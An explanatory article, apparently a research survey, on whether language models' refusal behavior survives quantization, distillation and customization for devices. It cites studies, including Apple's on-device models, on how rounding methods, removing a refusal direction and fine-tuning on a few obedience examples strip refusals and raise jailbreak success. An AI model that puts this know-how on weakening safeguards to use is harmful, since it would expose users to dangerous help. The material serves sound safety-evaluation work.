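# Does safety behavior survive when AI models are compressed, distilled and customized for devices?

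## From a laboratory model to a model inside a device

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Most people use these models through services that run in data centers. An on-device model runs on the user's phone, laptop or appliance, so it works without an internet connection and the user's words can stay on the device.

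Apple builds on-device models into iPhones, iPads and Macs. Google ships one, Gemini Nano, in Android phones, and publishes the weights of its Gemma models, now in their fourth generation, which other companies can put into their own products. Many toys and gadgets marketed as "AI" contain no language model. They use a microphone and a network connection to send the user's words to a model on a server, so no model has to be compressed to fit the device.

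Before releasing a new model, developers test its safety, including whether it refuses requests for help with crimes or self-harm. But the model in a device is rarely the one they tested. Someone has made it smaller, stored each weight in fewer bits, and often trained it further for one product. Each of these steps alters the computation that produces a refusal.

Developers shrink models mainly to reduce their demands on memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that a model has to fetch its weights from memory for every token it writes, and that the processor is mostly idle while it waits. Fetching one 64-bit value from off-chip memory uses roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, takes up 16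 gigabytes at full precision, the 16-bit form in which developers usually train and evaluate a model. That is more memory than most phones have. At 4 bits per weight, it would need about 4 gigabytes, run faster and use less battery.

### The chain and its actors

The base developer is the company that trains the original model. It first pretrains the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After this stage, the model has broad knowledge but rarely refuses requests. Most of what people call safety training happens in the next stage, post-training. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to push it toward answers that score well with human graders or automatic checks.

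The next step is to shrink the model. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher's answers or output probabilities. Pruning deletes parts of a network. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Someone may then add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay frozen. The last layer before the finished product is the runtime, the software that loads the model and feeds it text.

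The pipeline for Apple's 2025 on-device model, which has about 3 billion weights, departs far from this order. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes distilling the model before any safety training. Apple first trained the small model on about 14 trillion tokens. It then expanded a copy into a larger network with 64 "experts", specialized parts of which only some process any given token, and trained that copy on another trillion tokens. Finally, it retrained the small model on the last tenth of its data, about 1.4 trillion tokens, with the larger network as teacher, before moving on to post-training.

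Apple then compressed the model to 2 bits per weight, which leaves each weight only four possible values. Three billion weights take 6 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits, though the actual size is slightly larger because Apple kept the table that encodes the vocabulary at 4 bits. Rounding this coarse would badly damage a finished model, so Apple used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. This training went through the same stages as the original, with fewer iterations. Apple also trained adapters to recover some of the lost quality, using the same data recipe as for the base model. For the adapters that serve individual features, it included safety examples in the training data.

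So Apple's compressed model had several chances to relearn a refusal that the rounding had damaged, whereas an open model that a small company downloads and then rounds has none. Rounding a finished model also takes little computing. Patel and Singh note that GPTQ, a popular method for doing this, can process a model with 175 billion weights in a few hours of graphics-processor time. Evidence about one of these routes may not apply to the other.

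Apple is also unusual because it fills nearly every role in the chain. It trains the model, designs the chip (which determines the number formats that run efficiently), owns the operating system and sells the device. App developers come last, using the model through a programming interface described on Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page. The same interface now lets apps call server models such as Claude or Gemini. Under the previous operating systems, developers could also train their own adapters for Apple's model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page lists version 26.0.0 of the toolkit as the last, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, confirms that support ended with version 27 of the operating systems. Apple still uses adapters itself. Julien Simon, an engineer who studied the version 27 Mac software from outside, reports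 in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026) that the system loads the base model together with a small adapter for the task.

Elsewhere, different companies usually hold these roles. A laptop maker might use a volunteer's 4-bit copy of a Google Gemma model, run it on another firm's chip and let an app company tune it for customer service. The vendor is the device maker or app company that customizes a model and ships it in a product. A build is one exact shipped version, including its weights, number format, adapters and settings. Two builds with the same model name can answer the same request differently.

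### Measuring safety behavior

For an AI model inside a device, "safety" mostly means four kinds of behavior. The model should refuse harmful requests. It should keep refusing when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the safety training, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or encoding it. It should tell the truth. And it should answer harmless requests, including those that only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal.

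Testers measure refusals by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and having a judge label each reply. The judge may be a person, another model or a crude search for phrases like "I can't help with that". The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer.

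The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, answers 12 harmfully and gives useless or irrelevant replies to the other 8. Its refusal rate is 80 percent and its attack success rate is 12 percent. A heavily compressed model may give more useless replies, so its refusal rate can fall without the model doing more harm. Testers also must decide what counts as one attempt. If they try ten jailbreaks per request and record a success when any of them works, the attack success rate will be higher than if they count each try separately.

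The clean way to compare two builds is to give both the same prompts and report the paired shift, the change in the rate from one build to the other. However, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in this number. If compression makes a model answer five requests out of 100 that it used to refuse, and refuse five others that it used to answer, the paired shift is zero. The label churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is 10 percent. Anyone concerned about the five newly answered requests needs both numbers.

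Truthfulness needs tests of its own, usually questions with known answers. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still invent a dosage.

### Where refusal sits in a model

Refusals may be more fragile than a model's general ability. One reason to suspect this is that models learn to refuse late in training. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, while a developer can teach a model to refuse with very little data. The open model RealSafe-R1-7B, for example, got its safety training from about 15,000 examples.

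Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used that model to investigate which weights produce refusals. In two pairs of models, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into one of identical design without that training, then counted how many harmful prompts the second model refused. Each layer of these models has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's information separately. On three sets of 30 harmful prompts, copying RealSafe's MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying its attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In the second pair, copying the MLP weights also produced more refusals than copying the attention weights, though only 4 out of 30 on one test set.

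The refusals were also concentrated at a certain depth. Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that helped most. In networks of 28 and 32 layers, layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches. But in five of the searches, adding another safety-trained block at some point made the model refuse less. In the RealSafe pair, copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal, and the hybrid model refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

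The samples are small, and the researchers kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The counts therefore help locate the difference between the two models, but they don't measure how often either would refuse in ordinary use. The most useful result for compression is probably that the blocks' effects add up unevenly. If refusal depends on how blocks work together, slight damage to each one could cause more than slight damage to the whole.

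Other researchers have studied a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in that space by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. If *r* is this direction scaled to length one, replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r* removes the part of *h* that points along *r*. As Zong and colleagues recount, removing this one direction suppressed refusal in every model Arditi's group studied, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues disputed that refusal depends on a single direction and found whole cones of directions that can each control it, but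 in both accounts a small part of the activations has a large effect.

Where a rounding error falls in a reply also matters. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" probably will not. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a rounding error that switches the opening from refusal to compliance would change the entire answer, whereas an error in the middle of a paragraph might only replace one adjective with another.

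The usual compression methods do little to protect that choice. They are designed to keep a model's predictions close to the original's on ordinary text, where harmful requests are rare. Pruning looks especially risky. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work by Boyi Wei and others that traced safety to about 3 percent of a model's parameters. Pruning that happened to remove those parameters would harm refusals far more than general ability.

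Compression might also leave refusal mostly intact, because rounding errors scatter in many directions. If they were purely random in a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about one sixty-fourth of a typical error would point along any one direction, so a strong refusal signal could survive almost unchanged. But real rounding errors are not purely random, and they build up from layer to layer. The mechanism gives grounds for concern, but it isn't enough to predict how large the effect will be, or even whether refusal will become weaker or stronger. Finding out requires testing the same model before and after compression.

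### What Apple has published

Apple has released a comparison of that kind for quality. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that the on-device model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 67.8 at 16 bits to 64.4 at 2 bits with all the recovery methods in place. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple's server model, compressed less severely to about 3.6 bits per weight, fell from 80.0 to 79.2 on MMLU but rose from 89.1 to 90.2 on IFEval. These losses are modest for such severe compression, but neither test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request.

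Apple's 2025 account of its safety work is much less specific. The company described a taxonomy of sensitive content with 58 subcategories, human and automated grading of the foundation models, separate tests of each feature, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad output. It gave no scores and did not say whether the graders tested the 16-bit model or the 2-bit one. It could have been either, because in the same document Apple marked only some of its human comparisons with rival models as using the compressed version.

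Apple's next generation of models also raises the question of where the training data came from. Apple announced it in June 2026 as a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two of them run on devices. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, keeps them in flash storage and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time. The public release followed on 14 September, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026).

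Google's role is easy to overstate. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Apple had full access to Gemini, Google's leading model, and could train smaller models on its answers and reasoning. Apple's June announcement mentions neither Gemini nor distillation. The clearest statement comes from Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* quotes him telling reporters that four of the five models, including both on-device ones, were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors itself called this "distillation-based", but *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later attributed the phrase to Subramanya, apparently by mistake.

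Still, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs is distillation in the ordinary sense, even if Apple did not use the term. Apple has not said how much Gemini output it used, whether that output included refusals, or whether the students learned from finished answers or from Gemini's token-by-token probabilities. Simon notes that Core Advanced splits text into tokens with the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Google's Gemma 3. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to match probabilities token by token, but it does not prove that Apple did so.

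Apple confirmed that it compressed the new models with quantization-aware training and claimed "high accuracy" for the result, but it did not say how many bits it used per weight. Simon measured the larger on-device model's weight file at 4.95 gigabytes. If that file holds all 20 billion weights, the average is roughly 2 bits per weight.

Apple's published quality results for this generation compare new models with old ones. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6 percent of text prompts and preferred the predecessor on 23.3 percent. Graders also favored Core Advanced over Apple's earlier dictation system, by 44.7 to 17.6 percent. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of compression, because the architecture and training also changed. On safety, Apple described multilingual training, separate guardrail models and red teaming with native speakers, and reported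 "significant progress" without a number. Neither the 2025 report nor the 2026 announcement contains a refusal rate, an attack success rate or a safety comparison before and after compression, though Apple may well have run such tests privately.

The June announcement promised more in a technical report due "later this summer". No such report could be found as of early December 2026. When Simon examined Core Advanced in late October, Apple had also not published its model card, the short document in which a developer normally describes a model and its tests. Apple's license forbids reverse engineering, so Simon pieced together a model card from file reads, system logs and power readings.

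## What happens to refusals when weights are rounded

Apple has published how much compression lowers its models' benchmark scores, but not how it affects their refusals. Anyone can measure the effect on refusals in an open model by rounding its weights and giving the original and rounded versions the same harmful requests. Groups that have done this report results ranging from no measurable change to a model that stops refusing most of what it used to refuse. The number of bits per weight explains only part of that range.

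### Rounding a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, the code, and keeps one multiplier, the scale, for each block of weights. The software first finds the weight with the largest absolute value in the block and sets the scale *s* so that the codes just reach it. Then it divides every weight by *s* and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If that number lies outside the available codes, the software clamps it to the nearest code that exists. When the model runs, the device decodes each weight by multiplying its code by *s*. With *b* bits, a weight *w* gets the code

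*q* = clamp(round(*w* / *s*), −2^(*b*−1), 2^(*b*−1) − 1)

and comes back as *s* × *q*.

A block of four weights might hold the values 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.44. Four bits allow 16 codes, from −8 to 7. Matching −0.44 to the code −8 gives a scale of 0.055. Dividing the first weight, 0.31, by this scale gives 5.64, which rounds to 6 and decodes to 0.33. Two bits allow only the codes −2, −1, 0 and 1, so −0.44 is matched to −2 and the scale grows to 0.22.

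| Original weight | 4-bit code | Decoded | Error | 2-bit code | Decoded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| −0.12 | −2 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −1 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −0.44 | −8 | −0.44 | 0 | −2 | −0.44 | 0 |

The average error rises nearly sixfold, from about 0.011 to 0.065. At 4 bits the weights keep their signs and rough proportions. At 2 bits the third weight becomes zero, and the first two end up the same size, although one used to be 2.6 times the other. Clamping changed nothing here, but it would if the block also held a weight of 0.40. At 2 bits that weight would round to 2, a code that doesn't exist, so it would be clamped to 1 and come back as 0.22.

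The scales take up space too. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file of that kind uses 4.5 bits per weight. Larger blocks need fewer scales, but a single unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for more weights.

Most of the methods below round only the weights and do the arithmetic at 16 bits. A few also round the activations, and some software separately rounds the cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

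### How different methods choose the codes

Plain rounding picks the nearest code for each weight separately. But a layer multiplies its weights by their inputs and adds up the products, so the error in the sum is what matters. Suppose the first two weights in the example always receive the same input. Together they should contribute 0.31 − 0.12 = 0.19 times that input. After plain 2-bit rounding, they contribute 0.22 − 0.22 = 0.

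GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded. In this idealized case, it would round 0.31 to 0.22, a loss of 0.09, and add 0.09 to the second weight. That weight becomes −0.03 and rounds to 0. The pair now contributes 0.22, close to the correct 0.19, even though the second weight ends up slightly further from its original value than it would under plain rounding.

GPTQ runs the model on a sample of text, called calibration data, to learn which inputs to each layer tend to rise and fall together. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses a similar sample to find the weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs, then rescales those weights so that rounding them causes less error. Neither method retrains the model or checks whether it still refuses the requests it refused before.

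GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers and phones. In a label such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight, K marks a scheme that also compresses the scales, and M stands for a medium-sized mix that keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. As a result, a Q4_K_M file averages nearly 5 bits per weight. GGUF files can be made without calibration data, and so can models in NF4, a 4-bit format in Hugging Face's Transformers library. NF4 places more of its 16 levels near zero because most weights lie there. Vector methods such as AQLM and QuIP#, designed for very low bit widths, replace several weights at once with the closest entry in a table of short patterns.

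All of these methods start from a finished model. Quantization-aware training, which Apple uses, instead rounds the weights during training. The model computes with the rounded weights, while the training algorithm updates precise copies. Most small changes to a precise weight don't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the updates. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding step when calculating the gradient.

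### Builds that kept their quality and lost their refusals

Developers often check a rounded model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined this practice using 51 builds of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The builds included GGUF formats at seven levels of precision, five 4-bit AWQ versions and six 4-bit GPTQ versions. The study gave each build a nominal 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores included BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, and a measure of coherence.

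Kadadekar labeled a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met that definition. Mistral 7B at Q2_K narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
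| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine came from the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kadadekar's review rejected two more of those 11, evidently the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Only two of the 11 passed, apparently both versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

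The GGUF builds held up much better until about 3 bits. When a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labeled the replies, no build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points at Q4_K_M or above. The largest shift was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K, compared with 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. The refusal losses in the table use a different measure from these judge-scored figures, and the two don't always agree. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the refusal rates from the judge and from a simple phrase search differed by 65 points. One of the six Q4_K_M builds also failed the review, which considered both kinds of score. Kadadekar therefore set Q5_K_M as the minimum format and recommended testing even there.

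The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the collapses. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than the first judge, relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with it on 89.9 percent of them, and none of the ten builds changed category. Checking the activation direction associated with refusal would not have revealed the problem either. In every AWQ and GPTQ build, it stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would mean identical). Kadadekar also proposed a lightweight screening index based on how a model words its refusals.

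Still, this is the work of one independent researcher on small models. The prompts were single-turn and in English, and both judges were language models, so no person checked the labels. Kadadekar made all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds for the study, so a bad calibration sample or setting could have damaged many of them. The GGUF builds also ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, and that software, for example how it prepared the prompts, might explain some of the gap between formats.

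The quality scores are also somewhat suspect. Rounding a model's weights can't add knowledge, so the 8-point gain in BERTScore probably reflects a change in the style or length of its replies. Llama 3.2 1B may have become worse in ways that these scores missed, and a vendor who relied on them could overlook the decline.

### The same number of bits, different results

Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B can evidently keep refusing harmful requests at 4 bits. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) rounded both models to 4 bits with NF4 and gave them 520 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 0.4 percentage points and Qwen's by 0.8, although Qwen had failed in both of Kadadekar's 4-bit versions. Something in the particular AWQ and GPTQ builds, or in the software around them, caused the earlier failures.

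Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights and used human labels to correct the automatic ones. On average, 4-bit rounding lowered the refusal rate by 3.6 percentage points and raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.6. The other 1 point was replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. These estimates assume that the automatic labels are wrong equally often before and after rounding, and the 100 replies that people labeled were too few to confirm this.

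The average also hides large differences between models. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 18.5 points less often, and its label churn was 28.1 percent, so about 23 percent of the prompts went from refused to not refused and 5 percent went the other way. The refusal rates of four of the other models changed by 1.2 points or less. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) examines whether such shifts are larger than those that random noise of the same size would cause.

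AWQ and GPTQ don't always do much harm, either. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) applied both to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. On two English test sets, the attack success rate changed by less than 3 points in every case. Results were worse in other languages. Under GPTQ, the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B to harmful requests fell from 31.9 to 15.3 percent in Arabic and from 15.2 to 6.9 percent in Korean. Some of the replies that were no longer safe may have been nonsense rather than help, because the judge labeled invalid answers separately. But the model was already weak in both languages before rounding, so a device sold in Cairo or Seoul would start from a lower level of safety.

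GPTQ also stands out in a broader comparison, *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with seven techniques and tested them on more than 40 datasets. GPTQ had the lowest safety score of the three quantization methods on both models, keeping 84 percent of the original score on Llama and 87 percent on Qwen. AWQ kept 98 and 93 percent. Llama's entire loss under GPTQ came from jailbreaks, where its resistance score fell from 87 to 37. Its rate of refusing plainly worded misuse requests rose slightly, from 87.0 to 88.7. If this is right, testing with only direct requests would have missed the loss.

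The jailbreak scores are the weakest part of that study, though. The automatic judge's ratings matched human ratings on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak replies that people checked, and it sometimes marked a refusal as harmful because of odd spelling. Several scores are also suspiciously identical. Three differently compressed versions of Qwen each scored exactly 35.00 on 1,300 prompts, and the AWQ versions of Llama and Qwen both scored 77.85. The drop from 87 to 37 is still a good reason to test GPTQ builds with jailbreaks, but it is a poor estimate of how many jailbreaks would succeed.

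In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found that the safety ranking of rounding methods depends on the model. They filtered an existing test set down to 1,067 difficult requests and had another model judge the answers. At full precision, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.1 percent of the requests safely and Mistral 7B answered 84.8 percent safely. QUIK, a 4-bit method that leaves the most important weights unrounded, kept Llama at 93.3 percent, the best 4-bit result for that model, but had the worst result on Mistral, at 76.4 percent. AWQ did best on Mistral, at 83.1 percent, and came second on Llama.

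An expanded version of the study covered 66 quantized variants and added two forms of quantization-aware training. Again, no method was consistently the safest. The two training methods tended to do worse, even though they let the model adapt.

### Fewer bits, and the data used to adjust them

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of how bit width affects refusals, though the paper mainly proposes a way to repair rounded models. The tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model that complied with only 0.3 percent of the plain harmful requests at full precision. The figures below show this attack success rate after rounding, in percent.

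| Method | Trains on data? | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| AQLM | Yes | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| LLM-QAT | Yes, all weights | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA | Yes, an adapter | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |

Every method gets worse with fewer bits, and most of the added harm appears below 4 bits. But for the three methods that train on data, going from full precision to 8 bits adds between 15 and 41 points, and going from 8 to 4 adds less than 2 more. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, so the training probably caused most of that first jump. The training conversations were harmless, but they included no examples of refusing. QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning an already rounded model, so its poor results come at least partly from customization.

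AWQ's result is harder to explain. The method involves no training, yet the attack success rate at 8 bits shifted to 10.5 percent, a far larger change than other groups have found at that width. In Kadadekar's four 8-bit GGUF builds, the judge-scored refusal rate moved by at most 2.6 points. Of the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested at 8 bits, only one changed significantly, and it refused more. Al Hakim and colleagues found that two 8-bit formats, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed close to full precision on most tests. Chen's figures may reflect Llama 2 as much as AWQ. Under several other settings for how randomly the model picks its next token, the full-precision version gave harmful answers to 18 to 30 percent of the requests. Rounding to 4 bits with AWQ added 5 to 17 points.

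The training data mattered more than anything else in these experiments. Chen and colleagues replaced the harmless conversations with ten examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. At 4 bits, the attack success rate of the AQLM build rose from 18.5 to 77.4 percent. Ten superficially harmless examples that taught the model to obey any instruction had nearly the same effect, at 75.5 percent. With LLM-QAT, the rate was 82.9 percent after the obedience examples. For the openly harmful examples, the paper gives 71.2 percent in one place and 83.7 in another. Both methods train on the data, so these results don't show that a bad calibration sample would do the same to GPTQ, which only uses the text to decide how to round.

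LLM-QAT's 2-bit result is the closest measurement here to what Apple puts in its phones, because it combines 2-bit weights with quantization-aware training. The attack success rate was 36.9 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for the same method at 4 bits. This shows that quantization-aware training doesn't automatically protect refusals, but 36.9 percent is not an estimate for an iPhone, because Chen's group adapted a 2023 model with a small amount of general conversation, while Apple repeated its original training stages with the rounding in place.

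Rounding to 2 bits does not always make a model much less safe, even without such training. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, a 2-bit AQLM version of Llama 3.1 8B answered safely 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent at full precision and 84.4 percent for a 4-bit QuIP# version. Five linguists also read replies from the 2-bit QuIP# version and labeled 13.5 percent unsafe, up from 7.4 percent for the original. Gibberish and other errors rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent, so nearly half of the drop in safe replies was a loss of competence.

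For a vendor choosing a format, 8 bits has the best record, but it isn't a guarantee. In Al Hakim's tests, Gemma 7B produced only invalid replies after compression with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. GGUF files at Q5_K_M and above come next, with no rejected builds in Kadadekar's review. NF4 and Q4_K_M have usually done well, with exceptions. Among formats that involve no retraining, AWQ and GPTQ have caused the largest losses and also some of the smallest. Below 4 bits, losses of 10 points or more are common enough that a vendor should expect one until a test shows otherwise.

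### Why a quality score can miss the loss

A quality score averages a model's results on tasks it is supposed to perform. Most of those tasks don't include harmful requests, so a model can change its answer to every harmful request without lowering its score. Designers usually check rounding methods on standard benchmarks, so they can miss these changes too.

A drop in a quality score does not reliably signal a drop in refusals. In three of Kadadekar's six models, builds with lower BERTScores tended to refuse less, and in the other three they tended to refuse more. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Each model had only a few builds, so many of the individual correlations could be due to chance, but a developer would need them to have the same sign to use quality as a guide to safety. Von Rad and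 colleagues found a correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety across 17 compressed models, some of them pruned or distilled. That figure includes their doubtful jailbreak scores, so it is weaker evidence than Kadadekar's results for individual builds.

Conversely, rounding can lower a model's score on a safety exam without making it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Al Hakim's group applied GPTQ to Llama 3.1 8B, its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam about safety, fell from 76.5 to 34.7 percent. Its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent, so a vendor who used the exam to estimate that rate would have rejected the build for the wrong reason.

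A model can stop refusing without scoring lower on a safety exam. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which someone had deliberately removed the refusal direction. Human readers judged 37 percent of its replies unsafe, compared with 7 percent for the original, but both versions scored 73.9 on SafetyBench.

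## Why the same rounding weakens one model and tightens another

Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused far fewer harmful requests after 4-bit rounding, refused 10.2 points more of the same requests after 8-bit rounding. Audits of other models also found changes in both directions. Kadadekar found that refusals fell sharply, but Hari Prasad and Ritam Pal found in 2026 that 4-bit rounding changed little in most models and made some refuse more.

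One explanation is that refusal is so delicate that any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding will upset it. Some models would then become more compliant and others more likely to refuse, and audits would disagree because they tested different models. The other explanation is that the particular pattern of the rounding error matters, so two builds of one model could shift in opposite directions even if their errors were equally large. A vendor could learn a lot about the next 4-bit build from testing one if only the size of the error matters, but little if the pattern does.

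*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first view. The paper reports that light random noise in the weights or activations substantially weakened safety-trained models, and suggests that safety training may leave a model close to a sharp boundary between refusing and complying. However, ShengYun Peng and others found in 2024 that a model's average safety stayed intact when random changes kept its weights within a certain distance of the original. Enough noise can evidently break refusal, but Liu's group did not match its noise to the error of a real rounding method.

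### Kaya's experiment

Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia made that match in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The main 4-bit builds used plain rounding in groups of 64 weights, the default in a popular program for running models on Macs. Each original model and its rounded build answered the same prompts, and both always picked the most likely next token, so their answers involved no random sampling. Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

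The study had two settings. In the first, the model received one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue it. Refusal is weakest in that position, so any damage should be easiest to detect there. In the second, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself, which is closer to ordinary misuse. A judge model labeled every reply. For the first setting, Kaya also labeled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had written them.

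### Labels that change while the rate stays put

An 8-bit build predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, so Kaya used it to measure how many labels change when nothing important about the model has changed. Running the full-precision weights twice gave identical text, but the 8-bit builds reproduced only 8 percent of the original's replies word for word in Qwen 2.5, 35 percent in Llama and 7 percent in Qwen3. The judge's label changed for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of the prompts, respectively. The rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

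Many replies are borderline between safe and unsafe once someone has supplied the opening. A tiny rounding error in an early token can then change the label in either direction, so the same rounding can weaken one model and tighten another.

At 4 bits the label churn roughly doubled, to 18.0, 18.5 and 8.0 percent. Ordinary randomness can cause as much churn. Most products choose among likely tokens partly at random, and when Kaya did so, two runs of the same full-precision Llama weights disagreed on 18.9 percent of the prompts. In this setting the 4-bit Llama behaved much like a second run of the original. The 4-bit Qwen 2.5 did not, because its individual labels became both less stable and more often harmful.

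Rounding still changes some answers, even at 8 bits. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that 8-bit GGUF builds changed 21 decisions in one decision-making model and 25 in another, while the same software showed no drift of its own. The format matters because LLM.int8() also rounds the activations, and Abbas and colleagues found that regrouping the questions the computer processed together changed 57 to 119 percent as many multiple-choice answers as the rounding had.

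If a tester finds one request that the original model refuses and the 8-bit build answers, they have found a harmful reply but haven't shown that the build is weaker overall.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

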